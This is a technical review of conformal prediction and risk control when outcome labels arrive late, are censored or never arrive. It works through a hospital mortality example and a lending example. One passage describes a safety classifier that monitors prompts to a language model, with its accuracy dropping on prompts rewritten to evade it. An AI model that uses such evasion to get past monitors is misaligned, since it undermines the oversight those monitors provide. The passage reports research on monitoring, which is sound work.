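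Lucke, Hazard and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons learned*, measured the effect using records of 2,675 patients in Israel, 311 of whom were still in hospital when the data ended. For patients aged 60 to 80 who arrived in critical condition, a model that left out the unfinished cases estimated 30-day mortality at 63%, compared with 34% for a model that used the whole cohort. Deaths tended to come early among the sickest patients. *Census-Dependent Mortality of Ventilated Patients With COVID-19 in Israel* found that ventilated patients who died had much shorter hospital stays than those who survived.

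### Using patients before their window ends

Waiting discards some information, such as the fact that a patient admitted six days ago is still alive. Statisticians call such an outcome censored because observation stopped before the outcome was known. Several conformal methods for survival times can learn from both complete and censored cases. They weight each complete case by one divided by the probability that it was observed for long enough. *History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2026) explains that the weighted cases then represent the population as it would look without censoring.

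The hospital would know of a death on day 2 for patients admitted on 22 of the last 24 days, so such a death gets a weight of 24/22, or 1.09. It can confirm survivors from only 10 of those days, so each gets a weight of 24/10, or 2.4. With these weights, the 165 known deaths count as 240 and the 900 known survivors as 2,160, so deaths are again 10% of the total.

*Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) addresses a problem close to the hospital's. It combines such weights with Learn then Test to limit, with high probability, how many selected patients have an event before a fixed date. *Conformal Survival Bands for Risk Screening under Right-Censoring* (2025) uses the weights to correct the ranking of conformal scores.

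Another refinement, in *Conformal prediction for censored life history data* (2026), is to keep censored cases whose prediction sets are already certain to cover the outcome. In the running case, a patient whose set includes both "dies" and "survives" is covered on the day of admission, whatever happens later. Keeping such cases makes the coverage estimate more precise.

These methods require the length of observation to be unrelated to the outcome, at least among patients with the same records. Here that length depends on the admission date, so the methods require recent patients to have the same risks as earlier ones. They make better use of data from a stable period but give little protection if risks change, because all the confirmed survivors were admitted at least 14 days ago.

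### Recalibrating every day

If patients are exchangeable, the average guarantee holds each time the hospital recalibrates. Frequent recalibration also makes that guarantee more relevant. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) argues that the standard guarantee assumes a fresh calibration set before each round of use, whereas a practical clinical workflow involves calibrating once and seldom repeating it.

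High-probability guarantees hold less well across many calibration sets. In a year, the hospital uses about 36 calibration sets that have no patients in common. If each has a 5% chance of producing a threshold whose true risk exceeds the limit, the chance that at least one does is 84%.

Keeping all the old labels doesn't solve this by itself. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) studies a calibration set that keeps growing, with a new threshold at each size. It proves that under mild conditions the usual safety margins shrink too fast, so the true miscoverage is certain to exceed the limit at some point. The paper's method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk is at most α at every size of the calibration set.

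To achieve this, the user picks the least cautious threshold whose measured risk is at most α − γₙ. For losses between 0 and 1, and a limit α of at most one half, the safety margin is

γₙ = 1.44 × √(α(1 − α)hₙ / n), where hₙ = 2 ln(log₂(n/m) + 1) + ln(π²/(6δ)).

Here m is the smallest number of cases for which the margin is no larger than α. For a 10% limit on missed deaths and 95% confidence, m is 66. With fewer than 66 deaths in its records, the hospital has to flag everybody. The slowly growing first term of hₙ is needed because the hospital checks the data at every sample size.

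| Misses permitted with a 10% limit | 100 deaths | 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control (average guarantee) | 9 | 99 |
| 95% binomial bound (one calibration set) | 4 | 84 |
| Anytime-valid control (95%, all sizes at once) | 0 | 64 |

With few labels, the prediction sets are much larger than those of the weaker methods, but the gap shrinks as labels accumulate. In tests on ImageNet photographs, Hultberg and colleagues found that a small increase in the number of calibration cases was enough to match the weaker methods' set sizes.

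The method can handle delayed labels because its guarantee holds at every calibration set size at once, including today's, which counts only matured patients. But the guarantee applies to a set that only grows, so a hospital that keeps just its 1,000 most recent patients can't rely on it. The method also assumes independent draws from one distribution, and it weights a label from last year the same as one from two weeks ago. Hultberg and colleagues offer a version for a changed population, but it requires knowing exactly how much more or less common each combination of inputs and outcome has become.

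### If patients change during the wait

Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, drop the assumption that past and present patients are exchangeable, and calculate how much the guarantee can weaken as a result. The user gives each calibration case a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed without looking at the data, and picks the least cautious setting for which

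(Σ wᵢLᵢ(λ) + B) / (Σ wᵢ + 1) ≤ α,

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on case i. With all weights equal to 1, this is ordinary conformal risk control. For a monotone loss between 0 and B, the expected loss on the new case is then at most

α + B × Σ wᵢdᵢ / (Σ wⱼ + 1).

The distance dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole dataset would change if case i and the new case swapped places. If the cases are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of those two cases. If the cases are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero, so the extra term disappears.

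The extra term is roughly a weighted average of the distances, so it is much smaller than the error term in the previous section, which is their sum. If the distance is 0.001 for each of 100 deaths, the extra term adds at most 0.2 percentage points to the limit, instead of 10.

For a matured cohort, the size of the extra term depends on how long ago the patients were admitted. Suppose the mix of patients among those who die drifts slowly, so that the probability of any event changes by at most 0.1 percentage points a day. The 100 deaths in the cohort come from patients admitted 14 to 23 days ago, or 18.5 days on average. The extra term is then at most 2 × 18.5 × 0.1, or about 3.7 percentage points, and the 10% limit on missed deaths becomes 13.7%. If labels arrived within a day, the average time since admission would be 5.5 days and the extra term would be at most 1.1 points.

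Farinhas and colleagues suggest giving recent cases more weight when the data drift. That helps the hospital little, because even its newest complete cases are 14 days old. If each day's patients count 10% less than the next day's, the extra term falls only from 3.7 to 3.5 points. Using only the newest complete day lowers it to about 2.5 points but leaves ten deaths, too few to permit any misses. A better option is to keep all 100 deaths and calibrate to a stricter limit of 6.3%, which permits five misses and brings the bound back to 10%.

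All of this assumes a drift of 0.1 points a day. The hospital can estimate past drift from old labels, but it can't check the drift over the last two weeks until those outcomes arrive.

Farinhas and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with up to ten labels per case and a limit of 20% on the share of true labels missed. When the data drifted gradually, ordinary conformal risk control missed 22.5% on average and the weighted version 18.2%. With two sudden changes, the figures were 24.6% and 19.6%. But each label was available before the next prediction, so the weighted version could start adapting to a change almost immediately, whereas the hospital would have to wait two weeks.

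The new drug shows how serious that wait can be. Suppose the hospital is using the threshold of 0.11, which misses 9% of deaths, when the drug arrives on 1 June. Each day, seven patients with scores of at least 0.30 would have died without the drug, and it saves six of them. Deaths fall from ten a day to four, but the model still misses 0.9 a day, so the miss rate rises from 9% to 22.5%. The share of deaths with scores of at least 0.30 falls from 70% to 25%, a distance of 45 points, and the bound on the expected miss rate becomes 99%. The bound is still correct but no longer useful, and no choice of weights can improve it much before 15 June, when the first patients treated with the drug enter the calibration set. The last of the earlier patients don't leave the set until 24 June.

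## Can the threshold be corrected as late labels arrive, whatever the data do?

The guarantees so far depend on how much patients change, and those guarantees are too weak to use after the new drug arrives. Methods that correct the threshold as labels arrive require no assumptions about the change, but they guarantee only the average loss over a long run of patients.

Gibbs and Candès introduced one such method, adaptive conformal inference, in 2021. Online conformal risk control extends it from missed answers to other losses between 0 and 1. "Online" means the method handles cases one at a time and adjusts as it goes.

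### How the correction works

Suppose the hospital wants prediction sets that leave out the true outcome for 10% of patients, and suppose for now that it learns each outcome before the next patient arrives. As before, a set contains every answer whose conformal score is no higher than a threshold r. After patient t, the hospital changes the threshold to

rₜ₊₁ = rₜ + η(Lₜ − α),

where Lₜ is the loss (1 if the set missed the true outcome, 0 if not), α is the target of 0.10 and η is the step size. With a step size of 0.05, a miss raises the threshold by 0.045 and a correct set lowers it by 0.005. Nine correct sets cancel one miss, so the threshold stays level only if the sets miss one patient in ten.

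The scores lie between 0 and a maximum B, which is 1 for the hospital. When the threshold is at or above B, the set contains every answer and cannot miss, so the next change lowers the threshold. When the threshold is below 0, the set is empty and must miss, so the next change raises it. The threshold therefore never goes more than one step outside the range from 0 to B.

The guarantee follows from this limit alone. Over T patients, the changes add up to the final threshold minus the first one, so

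average loss − α = (final threshold − first threshold) / (ηT).

The difference between the two thresholds is at most B + η, so the average loss is within B/(ηT) + 1/T of the target. For the hospital's 36,500 patients in a year, this margin is less than 0.06 percentage points. The argument doesn't use probability, so the bound holds even if an opponent who knows every threshold chooses the patients.

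Adaptive conformal inference adjusts a level instead of the threshold itself. The level determines which recent conformal score becomes the threshold. At a level of 0.10, for example, about 10% of recent scores exceed the threshold. A miss lowers the level, which makes the next sets larger. The same argument applies because a level below 0 gives a full set and a level above 1 gives an empty one.

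The hospital can control the model's false positives in the same way. It changes the flagging threshold only when it learns that a patient has survived, raising it if the model had flagged that patient and lowering it if not. Flagging nobody produces no false positives and flagging everybody produces one for each survivor, as the argument requires.

The argument no longer holds if the most cautious setting can still fail. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (Tu and Giesecke, 2026) replaces the full set with a smaller, more informative one based on the largest score among comparable cases. That set can miss the true outcome, so the level has no automatic lower limit, and the method needs further assumptions to recover a long-run guarantee. The hospital would have the same problem controlling missed deaths if the senior doctor could review only 24 patients a day, because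 lowering the threshold further would not help if 24 reviews still left too many missed deaths.

### One shared threshold

With delayed labels, the hospital can keep a single threshold and apply each loss when it arrives. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* proves that the average loss is then within

B/(ηT) + (d_max + 1)/T

of the target, where d_max is the longest delay, counted in patients.

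For the proof, suppose the hospital admits nobody after patient T but waits for the remaining labels. Every loss then moves the threshold exactly once, so the total movement still determines the average loss. The delay only affects how far the threshold can stray. When the threshold passes B, new sets can't miss, but the losses of up to d_max + 1 earlier patients may not have arrived yet, and each can raise the threshold by another η(1 − α). Below 0, each late loss can lower it by another ηα. Together these extend the range by η(d_max + 1), and dividing by ηT gives the second term.

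The hospital's delay is 14 days, or 1,400 patients. After a year, the first term is 1/(0.05 × 36,500) = 0.0005 and the second is 1,401/36,500 = 0.0384, a total of 0.039. The year's average miss rate is therefore at most 13.9%. If the hospital instead uses the rule to hold false positives to 20% of survivors, the total is almost the same, because counting only survivors reduces the number awaiting labels and the number in a year by the same proportion. At most 23.9% of the year's survivors would be false positives.

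The bound is much weaker over short periods. After 30 days it is 0.47, and it takes almost four years to fall below 0.01.

This bound holds for any pattern of delays up to the maximum, even if the delays depend on the outcome. In the previous section, early deaths biased the calibration sets because the matching survivals were missing. Here, early deaths may move the threshold too far for a while, but the survivals also move it when they arrive, and each patient counts once. The hospital has to follow every pending case until its label arrives, but a later section drops that requirement.

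### Interleaved levels

El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, study a different rule. When a label arrives, they correct the level they used for that particular case and apply the result to a new one:

new level = old level + γ(α − e),

where γ is the step size and e is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. At the hospital, the outcome of patient 1 determines the level for patient 1,401, whose outcome determines the level for patient 2,801, and so on. Patient 2 starts another chain, and there are 1,400 chains in all.

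Within a chain, each label arrives before the next prediction, so the argument for immediate labels applies. El Halabi and Brandt add up the results and find that the average error is within

(1/(γT)) × Σ max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + τ/T

of the target. The sum runs over the τ chains, and α₁ is the level at which a chain starts. If every chain starts at 0.10, the first term is 1,400 × 0.9/(0.05 × 36,500) = 0.69 and the second is 0.04, which makes 0.73.

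This is almost 19 times the bound for the shared threshold, although both use a step size of 0.05. The second terms are practically equal. The first terms differ because a wrong starting level takes many corrections to fix, and each chain must be corrected separately with only 26 patients a year, while the shared threshold is corrected once using everyone's labels.

However, with the same step size, the shared threshold moves faster than the chains, because it takes 1,400 steps in two weeks while each chain takes one. If the hospital divided the shared threshold's step size by 1,400 to match their speeds, the shared threshold's bound would rise to 0.81. The gap between the bounds therefore comes from the difference in speed, and the shared threshold's speed has its own drawback.

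The figure of 0.73 also overstates how far the miss rate can rise above 10%. Most of it allows for a level climbing from 0.10 to 1, which happens only when misses are too rare, and a miss rate can't be more than 10 points below 10%. When misses are too frequent, a level can fall only from 0.10 to −0.05, so by the same algebra the year's miss rate is at most about 21.5%, compared with 13.9% for the shared threshold.

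A common way to handle delay is to split the rounds among separate copies of a method. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) does this with a method that limits regret, the amount by which total loss exceeds a benchmark's. The regret bound for a single copy grows with the number of rounds to the power 2/3, so using n copies multiplies the overall bound by the cube root of n, which is about 11 for 1,400 copies.

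### Overshoot

The shared threshold has the smaller bound, but it can move much further. With a step size of 0.05, delayed losses can push it as high as 1 + 0.05 × 0.9 × 1,401, or about 64, and as low as about −7. Only values between 0 and 1 affect the sets differently.

It doesn't take an opponent to produce such extremes. Suppose a change in the patients doubles the miss rate from 10% to 20%, every label arrives after exactly 14 days, and each day's losses equal their average. The threshold then moves as follows:

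| Days after the change | Prediction sets | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 14 | Miss 20% of patients | Unchanged |
| About 15 to 42 | Full | Rises to about 7, then falls |
| About 44 to 59 | Empty | Falls to about −6, then rises |
| About 59 to 197 | Full | Rises to about 63, then falls |

From day 14, the new labels raise the threshold by 0.5 a day, so the sets are full within two days. But labels from the first two weeks keep arriving until day 28 and push the threshold far above 1. Labels from the full sets then lower it by 0.5 a day. It passes through the useful range around day 43, but two more weeks of those labels are still to come, so it falls well below 0. The hospital then issues empty sets for about 15 days before the first label from an empty set arrives. Those 1,500 or so misses raise the threshold to about 63, and it takes more than four months to come down.

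Smaller steps prevent these swings. In *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization*, Wang, Zhou and Dobriban (2026) note that delay can increase overshoot because a method makes several predictions before the labels show the effect of a correction. They limit the step size to 0.5 divided by the delay, which they call a tuning heuristic. For the hospital, the limit is 0.5/1,400, or about 0.00036. At that step size, two weeks of labels with a 20% miss rate raise the threshold by only 0.05.

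| Rule | Step size | Bound after one year | Range of threshold or level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threshold | 0.05 | 0.039 | −7 to 64 |
| Shared threshold, limited step | 0.00036 | 0.115 | −0.05 to 1.45 |
| Interleaved levels | 0.05 | 0.73 | −0.05 to 1.05 |
| Interleaved levels, large step | 0.5 | 0.107 | −0.5 to 1.5 |

With the limited step, the shared threshold has almost the same bound as interleaved levels with a large step, but it recovers slowly. If it has to rise by 0.25 to bring the miss rate back from 20% to 10%, this takes more than 70 days after the first new labels arrive. With interleaved levels and a step of 0.5, a single miss lowers a level from 0.10 to −0.35, and that chain then issues full sets for about its next seven patients.

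Wang and colleagues also count pending predictions, but only to break ties between set sizes, and the count doesn't change the correction itself. Their method considers several set sizes for each case and picks the one that seems to lead to the best decision. If several sizes tie, it picks a smaller set when misses so far are below target and a larger one otherwise. With delayed labels, the tally of misses leaves out pending cases, so the method adds an estimate for each, equal to the miss rate that the set chosen for that case was meant to have.

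Wang and colleagues tested the method on four decision problems. The one with the longest delays used complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A language model predicted whether a company would pay the consumer, and the method decided which complaints to flag for review. Because the database doesn't record when a complaint closes, they assumed that labels arrived after 15 days, or after 60 days if the company responded late. The limit on the step size lowered it from 0.05 to about 0.033.

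The sets covered 90% of the true outcomes. Among 203,357 complaints, flagging directly from the model's probabilities produced 35,288 false positives and 1,600 missed payments, while the new method produced 15,796 and 2,805. Wang and colleagues weighted a missed payment nine times as heavily as a false positive, so the average loss fell from 0.244 to 0.202. When they delayed every label by 60 days and reduced the step size to match, the average loss was 0.201.

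These figures are for the whole method, so they don't isolate the effect of the smaller steps or the pending count. The population also changed slowly, so two-month-old labels were probably still informative. The share of complaints that led to a payment fell from 4.5% in 2019 to 1.9% in 2024. The long-run guarantee applies to the coverage of the sets and doesn't limit the number of false positives.

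### How long a label stays informative

El Halabi and Brandt argue that the effect of a delay depends on how long the conditions behind a label last. They divide the delay τ by a memory length L, the time the relevant correlation takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value. If a wave of influenza affects the hospital's errors and its memory length is 60 days, a 14-day delay gives a ratio of 0.23, and about 79% of the correlation remains when the labels arrive. For a heatwave with a memory length of three days, the same delay gives a ratio of 4.7, and about 1% remains.

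They tested the ratio on simulated forecast errors, using the interleaved rule and a 10% target. Most simulations had 7,000 time steps and delays from 1 to 40 steps, with ten random repetitions for each setting. The three processes with a memory were:

- **AR(1):** each error is a fixed fraction of the last one plus new noise.
- **GARCH(1,1):** large errors tend to follow large errors, but their signs are unpredictable.
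- **Markov switching:** the errors alternate at random between two regimes, which differ in their mean, their variance or both.

El Halabi and Brandt measured performance with the interval score, which is the width of the prediction interval plus a penalty for misses, so lower is better. If the ratio explains the effect of delay, processes with different memory lengths should have similar scores at the same ratio. To test this, they measured how much less the scores varied when grouped by ratio instead of by delay.

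| Process | Reduction in variation |
|---|---|
| AR(1) | 79% |
| GARCH(1,1) | 46% |
| Markov switching, variance | 27% |
| Markov switching, mean and variance | 10% |
| Markov switching, mean | 9% |

The ratio worked best for AR(1), where errors persist. At ratios below about 1, interval scores were generally better than those for independent errors with the same variance, and large steps worked best. Above 1, the advantage disappeared and the best step size was usually close to the smallest tested. Some of the gains came with a loss of coverage, which was only 83% to 86% with the longest memory and short delays, against a target of 90%.

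GARCH(1,1) showed no clear turning point at a ratio of 1. For Markov switching, the ratio explained little of the overall score, but it did explain when scaling the intervals to the current regime's variability helped. Grouping by ratio reduced the variation in that benefit by more than 80%. Scaling helped less as the ratio rose, because the regime had often changed by the time the outcome occurred.

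The worst coverage errors within short stretches of the AR(1) data generally grew with the ratio, but the ratio didn't explain them. As a control, El Halabi and Brandt simulated independent errors, for which old labels carry no information about the next error. Delay then made no difference, and larger steps only made the intervals worse, by about 7% at a step size of 0.128.

### What a good average can hide

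A hospital could meet the 10% target without any model by repeatedly issuing nine full sets and then an empty one. Only the empty set misses, so the average miss rate is exactly 10%. Similarly, flagging nobody for four days and everybody on the fifth gives a false positive rate of 20%. The shared threshold with a step size of 0.05 ended up in much the same pattern, issuing empty sets for about 15 days in every 155 and averaging a 10% miss rate over the cycle.

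A stricter guarantee doesn't rule this out. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) keeps the number of misses within 10% of the predictions made so far at every round, not only in the long run. Nine full sets followed by an empty one meet that condition. To handle a delay of d rounds, the method runs d + 1 copies, each with its own quota of misses. At the hospital, none of the 1,401 copies could allow a miss in its first nine predictions, so every patient would get a full set for the first 126 days.

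Misses can cluster even when the prediction sets are sensible. *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings* (2022) tracked the number of consecutive misses up to each moment, which would average 1/9 if misses were independent and occurred 10% of the time. On real data, the average was higher for a method that controlled only the long-run miss rate, so the researchers had to control the length of these runs separately.

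As with split conformal prediction, a subgroup can also have many more errors than the average. The same 2022 paper found a similar problem when predicting the distance to each point in an image. Controlling errors over the whole image left coverage at the centre below 60% in 17% of time steps. Controlling errors at the centre as well reduced that share to 9.9%.

The hospital could keep a separate threshold for older patients. With 40 of them a day, 560 would be awaiting labels at any time and 14,600 would arrive in a year, so the bound would be 0.040, hardly worse than the bound for all patients. But separate thresholds only protect groups that the hospital has defined in advance and can recognise at admission.

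The guarantee does not limit the chance of a miss for a single patient. El Halabi and Brandt derive a limit that holds on average, but they must assume that conditions follow a stationary random process and that the miss rate changes smoothly with the level. Suppose the ideal level moves by one percentage point on average during the delay, and the miss rate changes by at most as much as the level does. Their bound then allows a root-mean-square deviation of 39 percentage points from the target, even with the best step size, about 0.14.

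The most serious gap is the period just after a change. If the sets miss 30% of the 1,400 patients admitted in the first two weeks after the drug arrives, that is 280 more misses than the target allows. These extra misses raise the year's average miss rate by less than 0.8 percentage points, and later corrections can offset them by making the sets for other patients larger than necessary.

El Halabi and Brandt simulated such changes by suddenly shifting the mean or the spread of the errors. Coverage generally fell further when the delay was longer or the change was larger, but it didn't always take longer to recover when the delay was longer. After the largest shift in the mean, coverage took 131 steps to recover with a delay of 5 and 114 with a delay of 40. The researchers had chosen the best step size for each delay, and the larger steps at long delays may have sped up recovery once labels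 arrived. In a live system, the operator would have to choose the step size without knowing what kind of change was coming.

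## What if some labels never arrive?

The long-run guarantee for a shared threshold holds only if every label eventually arrives. A hospital may lose touch with some patients at random, or have too few staff to follow them all. A lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. A doctor who acts on a warning may prevent the death that the model predicted.

Weighting can correct for labels that are missing at random or because of a staff shortage. When a loan is refused or a death is prevented, the lender or hospital has to treat some people differently to learn what would have happened otherwise, or rely on assumptions that its data can't confirm.

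### Labels lost at random

Suppose the hospital has to trace patients after discharge, and it learns the outcome for 75% of younger patients but only 25% of older ones. Among the 1,000 calibration patients, the model was wrong about 24 of the 600 younger patients and 56 of the 400 older ones, an overall error rate of 8%. On average, the hospital will have 450 labels from younger patients, with 18 errors, and 100 from older patients, with 14 errors. The error rate among these labels is 32/550, or 5.8%.

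Inverse probability weighting, the method behind the earlier weights for censored cases, divides each observed loss by the chance of observing it:

estimated risk = (1/n) × Σ oᵢLᵢ/pᵢ,

where oᵢ is 1 if label i arrives and 0 if not, and pᵢ is the probability that it arrives. The 18 errors now count as 18/0.75 = 24 and the 14 errors as 14/0.25 = 56, which brings the estimate back to 80/1,000, or 8%. It is unbiased because oᵢ/pᵢ averages 1 for every patient. But the older patients' labels each count four times, so the 550 labels are only about as informative as 417 equally weighted ones.

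The method requires the hospital to know the probabilities, and none of them can be zero. Whether it works also depends on why labels go missing. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024), a study of credit scoring, describes the three standard cases. Labels are missing completely at random if every label has the same chance of being lost, which wastes data but causes no bias. They are missing at random if the chance depends only on recorded attributes such as age, and weighting can then correct the bias. They are missing not at random if the chance also depends on the outcome among people with the same attributes. If bereaved families answer the hospital's letters less often than survivors do, weighting by age won't correct for the missing deaths.

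The same weights work in the online update. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) divides each correction by the probability of seeing the label and makes no correction when the label is missing. With a step size of 0.05, a 10% target and a 25% chance of seeing each label, a miss raises the hospital's threshold by 0.18, compared with 0.045 without the weights, and a correct set lowers it by 0.02, compared with 0.005. If the labels that arrive do so immediately, the expected average loss is within B/(ηT) + 1/(pT) of the target, which is less than 0.1 percentage points after a year. This expectation averages over which labels arrive, and in any single year chance adds a deviation of about 0.3 percentage points.

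In *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025) extended the method to use prior knowledge about the scores. They tested it on using radio signals to locate devices in three buildings, with label probabilities of 50%, 30% and 10%. Over 2,400 predictions, the miss rate converged to the 10% target. Their bound depends on the smallest label probability, so one group that rarely supplies labels can weaken it for everyone.

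### Too few staff to follow everyone

Now suppose nurses have to phone patients to learn their outcomes, and they can keep only 20 of the 1,400 pending patients on their list. If they always kept the 20 most recent, each patient would drop off after about five hours, so the hospital would learn of only a few very early deaths and would never confirm a survival.

*Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* chooses at random whom to follow and for how long:

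1. If a patient's prediction set is full or empty, the hospital already knows that the loss is 0 or 1. It corrects the threshold at once and doesn't follow the patient.
2. For any other patient, it draws a random tracking time. F(d) is the probability that this time is at least d.
3. If the list has a free place, the patient stays on it until the label arrives or the tracking time runs out.
4. When a label arrives after a delay d, the threshold moves by η(L − α)/F(d).

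Suppose half of all tracking times last at least three days and a tenth last at least 14. A death on day 3 then has a weight of 2, and a survival confirmed on day 14 has a weight of 10. The nurses are more likely to observe early deaths than later outcomes, and the weights correct for this.

For any pattern of delays up to d_max, the expected average loss is within

B/(ηT) + (K + 1)/(F(d_max)T) + e^(−K × h(ℓ/K)), where h(x) = x − 1 − ln x,

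of the target. K is the number of places on the list, and ℓ is the sum of F(d) over all delays from 1 to d_max, which must be at most K. It limits how many earlier patients the nurses would be following on average if the list had no limit. The second term reflects the largest weight, 1/F(d_max), which up to K + 1 late labels can carry. The third limits how often the list is full. A patient who arrives then gives no label, and the weights don't make up for it.

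Following more patients shrinks the second term but increases the third. For arbitrary delays, the hospital gets the best bound by following each patient to the end with a fixed probability and otherwise not at all. The table shows the result for the hospital after one year, without the term B/(ηT).

| Places on the list | Share of patients followed | Bound on the gap from the target |
|---|---|---|
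| 1 | 1 in 6,700 | 83 points |
| 4 | 1 in 1,500 | 27 points |
| 20 | 1 in 154 | 9.6 points |
| 100 | 1 in 20 | 5.8 points |
| No limit | All | 3.8 points |

Twenty places are a small fraction of the 1,400 pending patients, yet the bound is only about two and a half times as large as with no limit. In practice, though, the large weights make the threshold jump. With a step size of 0.05, a single miss raises the threshold by 0.05 × 0.9 × 154, or 6.9, and the hospital then issues full sets for almost two weeks until the threshold comes back down. Dividing the step size by 154 prevents such jumps but raises the bound by 8.4 points to 18.

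With the best lottery, the gap apart from B/(ηT) is at most

(2e + 1) × (d_max/T)^(K/(K+1)).

The exponent K/(K + 1) determines how quickly this bound shrinks as patients accumulate. With one place, the exponent is 1/2, so halving the bound takes four times as many patients. It takes about 2.4 times as many with four places, and twice as many with no limit. A capacity of around ln(T/d_max) is enough to match the unlimited rate up to a constant factor. For the hospital, that is only three or four places, but the table shows that the constant factor is large.

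If the delays are independent draws from a known distribution, the hospital can do better by dropping cases whose labels are unlikely to arrive soon. The bound then depends on the mean delay instead of the maximum. The running case doesn't meet this condition, because deaths produce labels sooner than survivals do.

The paper's experiments used simulated delays and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. In the first experiment, a model marked tumours in 2,151 medical images. The target was to miss at most 10% of tumour pixels, and the mean delay was 32 images. With one place, a simple rule that followed the most recent cases missed nearly every tumour pixel, and it needed eight places to reach the target. The new method came closer to the target as the number of places grew, and with 32 places it marked areas as small as those of the unlimited method. In a test on 3,610 questions, the simple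 rule needed 16 places to reach a target loss of 30%.

In two further experiments, delays of similar length came in long runs. The first used 20,000 image classifications with a target loss of 2%, and four places were enough for the lottery to perform about as well as the unlimited method. A version designed for independent delays ended with almost twice the target loss when the runs were longest. In the second experiment, a radio station chose a set of candidate beams from 11 options. The lottery's sets contained about seven beams when it had one place, and were about the same size as the unlimited method's when it had eight or more places.

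### Asking for a label instead of predicting

Sometimes an operator can get a label by asking a person, but must then give up the automatic prediction for that case. For example, a lightweight monitor might check users' prompts to a language model and send some of them to a human reviewer. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* studies an extreme version, in which labels arrive only for the cases sent to the reviewer, so the monitor's own predictions are never checked.

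The method sends each case for labeling with a fixed probability ε. When a label arrives, the method scores every candidate threshold m from 0 to 1 on that case. A threshold scores 0 if its set misses the true answer and 1 − m(1 − β) if the set contains it. Among thresholds whose sets contain the answer, smaller ones, which give smaller sets, therefore score higher. The user sets β between 0 and 1, and a higher β puts more weight on coverage. The method divides the observed scores by ε to estimate each threshold's total score over all cases, and it chooses thresholds with higher estimates more often.

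The benchmark for regret here is the total score of the best single threshold in hindsight. With M candidate thresholds and a learning rate η, which sets how strongly the method favours thresholds that have done well, the expected regret is at most

ln(M)/η + εT + ηT/ε.

The middle term is the cost of the queries, each of which scores 0. The last term grows when labels are scarce. Setting ε = T^(−1/3) and η = T^(−2/3) × √ln(M) balances the terms and gives

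T^(2/3) × (2√ln(M) + 1).

Dividing this by T gives the most that expected coverage can fall below β if each query counts as a miss. With 32 candidate thresholds, a monitor that handles 36,500 prompts would query about 1,100 of them (3%), and its expected coverage would be at least β − 0.14. Setting β = 1 removes any preference for smaller sets but still guarantees only 86% coverage.

The paper proves that querying the cases that look most informative can't improve the worst-case bounds, although it may help when the data have a pattern to exploit.

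In the paper's test, a classifier sorted prompts into one safe class and 13 kinds of risk. Its accuracy fell from 78.5% on ordinary prompts to 59.1% on prompts rewritten to evade it. The method queried about 5% of the labels. To reach similar coverage, it needed somewhat larger prediction sets than adaptive conformal inference, which used every label. At β = 0.75 on the rewritten prompts, increasing the number of candidate thresholds from eight to 64 cut the average set from 5.75 classes to 2.99, but coverage fell from 77.6% to 72.1%.

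This approach suits tasks where a person can supply the answer immediately. It doesn't suit the hospital's task, because no reviewer can know on the day of admission whether a patient will be alive in two weeks.

### Labels that depend on the model's decision

Researchers use the term selective labels for outcomes they can observe only after a particular decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a court can't observe whether a defendant it detains would have failed to appear or committed another crime.

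Take an invented lender whose model flags likely defaulters, and suppose the lender refuses everyone it flags. Out of 1,000 applicants:

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 760 | 40 |
| Refused | 120 | 80 |

The lender sees outcomes only for approved applicants, and the model's error rate among them is 40/800, or 5%. Its error rate across all applicants is (40 + 120)/1,000, or 16%, because it was also wrong about the 120 refused applicants who would have repaid. These unobserved errors are all of the model's false positives, and they affect about 14% of the applicants who would repay.

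Without more information, the lender knows only that the error rate is between 4% (if every refused applicant would have defaulted) and 24% (if all would have repaid). Inverse probability weighting doesn't help, because refused applicants have no chance of producing a label and the formula would divide by zero. The lender could extrapolate from similar approved applicants, but staff may have refused people for reasons missing from the data. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of manual refusals based on court judgments that aren't among the model's inputs. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also obtains only a range of possible values when a judge knows more than the records contain, unless it adds assumptions about the missing labels.

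The lender can estimate the missing outcomes with a random audit. Suppose it approves each applicant it would otherwise refuse at random, with a 10% probability. It makes 20 extra loans, of which 12 are repaid and eight default. Each of these loans has a weight of 10, so the 12 repayments represent 120 false positives, and the estimated error rate is (40 + 120)/1,000 = 16%. The estimate is unbiased because the lender set the approval probability itself, so hidden differences between applicants can't affect that probability. The lender can use the same weights to choose a threshold that limits false positives.

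An audit this small gives an imprecise estimate, with a standard deviation of about 3.3 percentage points over 1,000 applicants and about one point over 10,000. The lender also pays for eight more defaults per 1,000 applicants and has to wait months for the results. Prati and de Faria analyse the same design, with labels for every approved case and for a random sample of the refused ones. They point out that without an audit, nobody can check an estimate of the model's performance on the refused cases.

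Some lenders have run such audits. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) used data from a German company that had granted 1,967 small loans without scoring the applicants. These loans defaulted at 1.7 times the rate of loans approved in the usual way. Kozodoi and colleagues used a sample of randomly approved loans to test methods that infer the missing outcomes. Retraining the model on inferred outcomes brought only modest gains. Using prior knowledge about refused applicants to evaluate the model worked better, and the results suggested that the lender would make about 8% more profit if it used these evaluations to decide how many applicants to accept.

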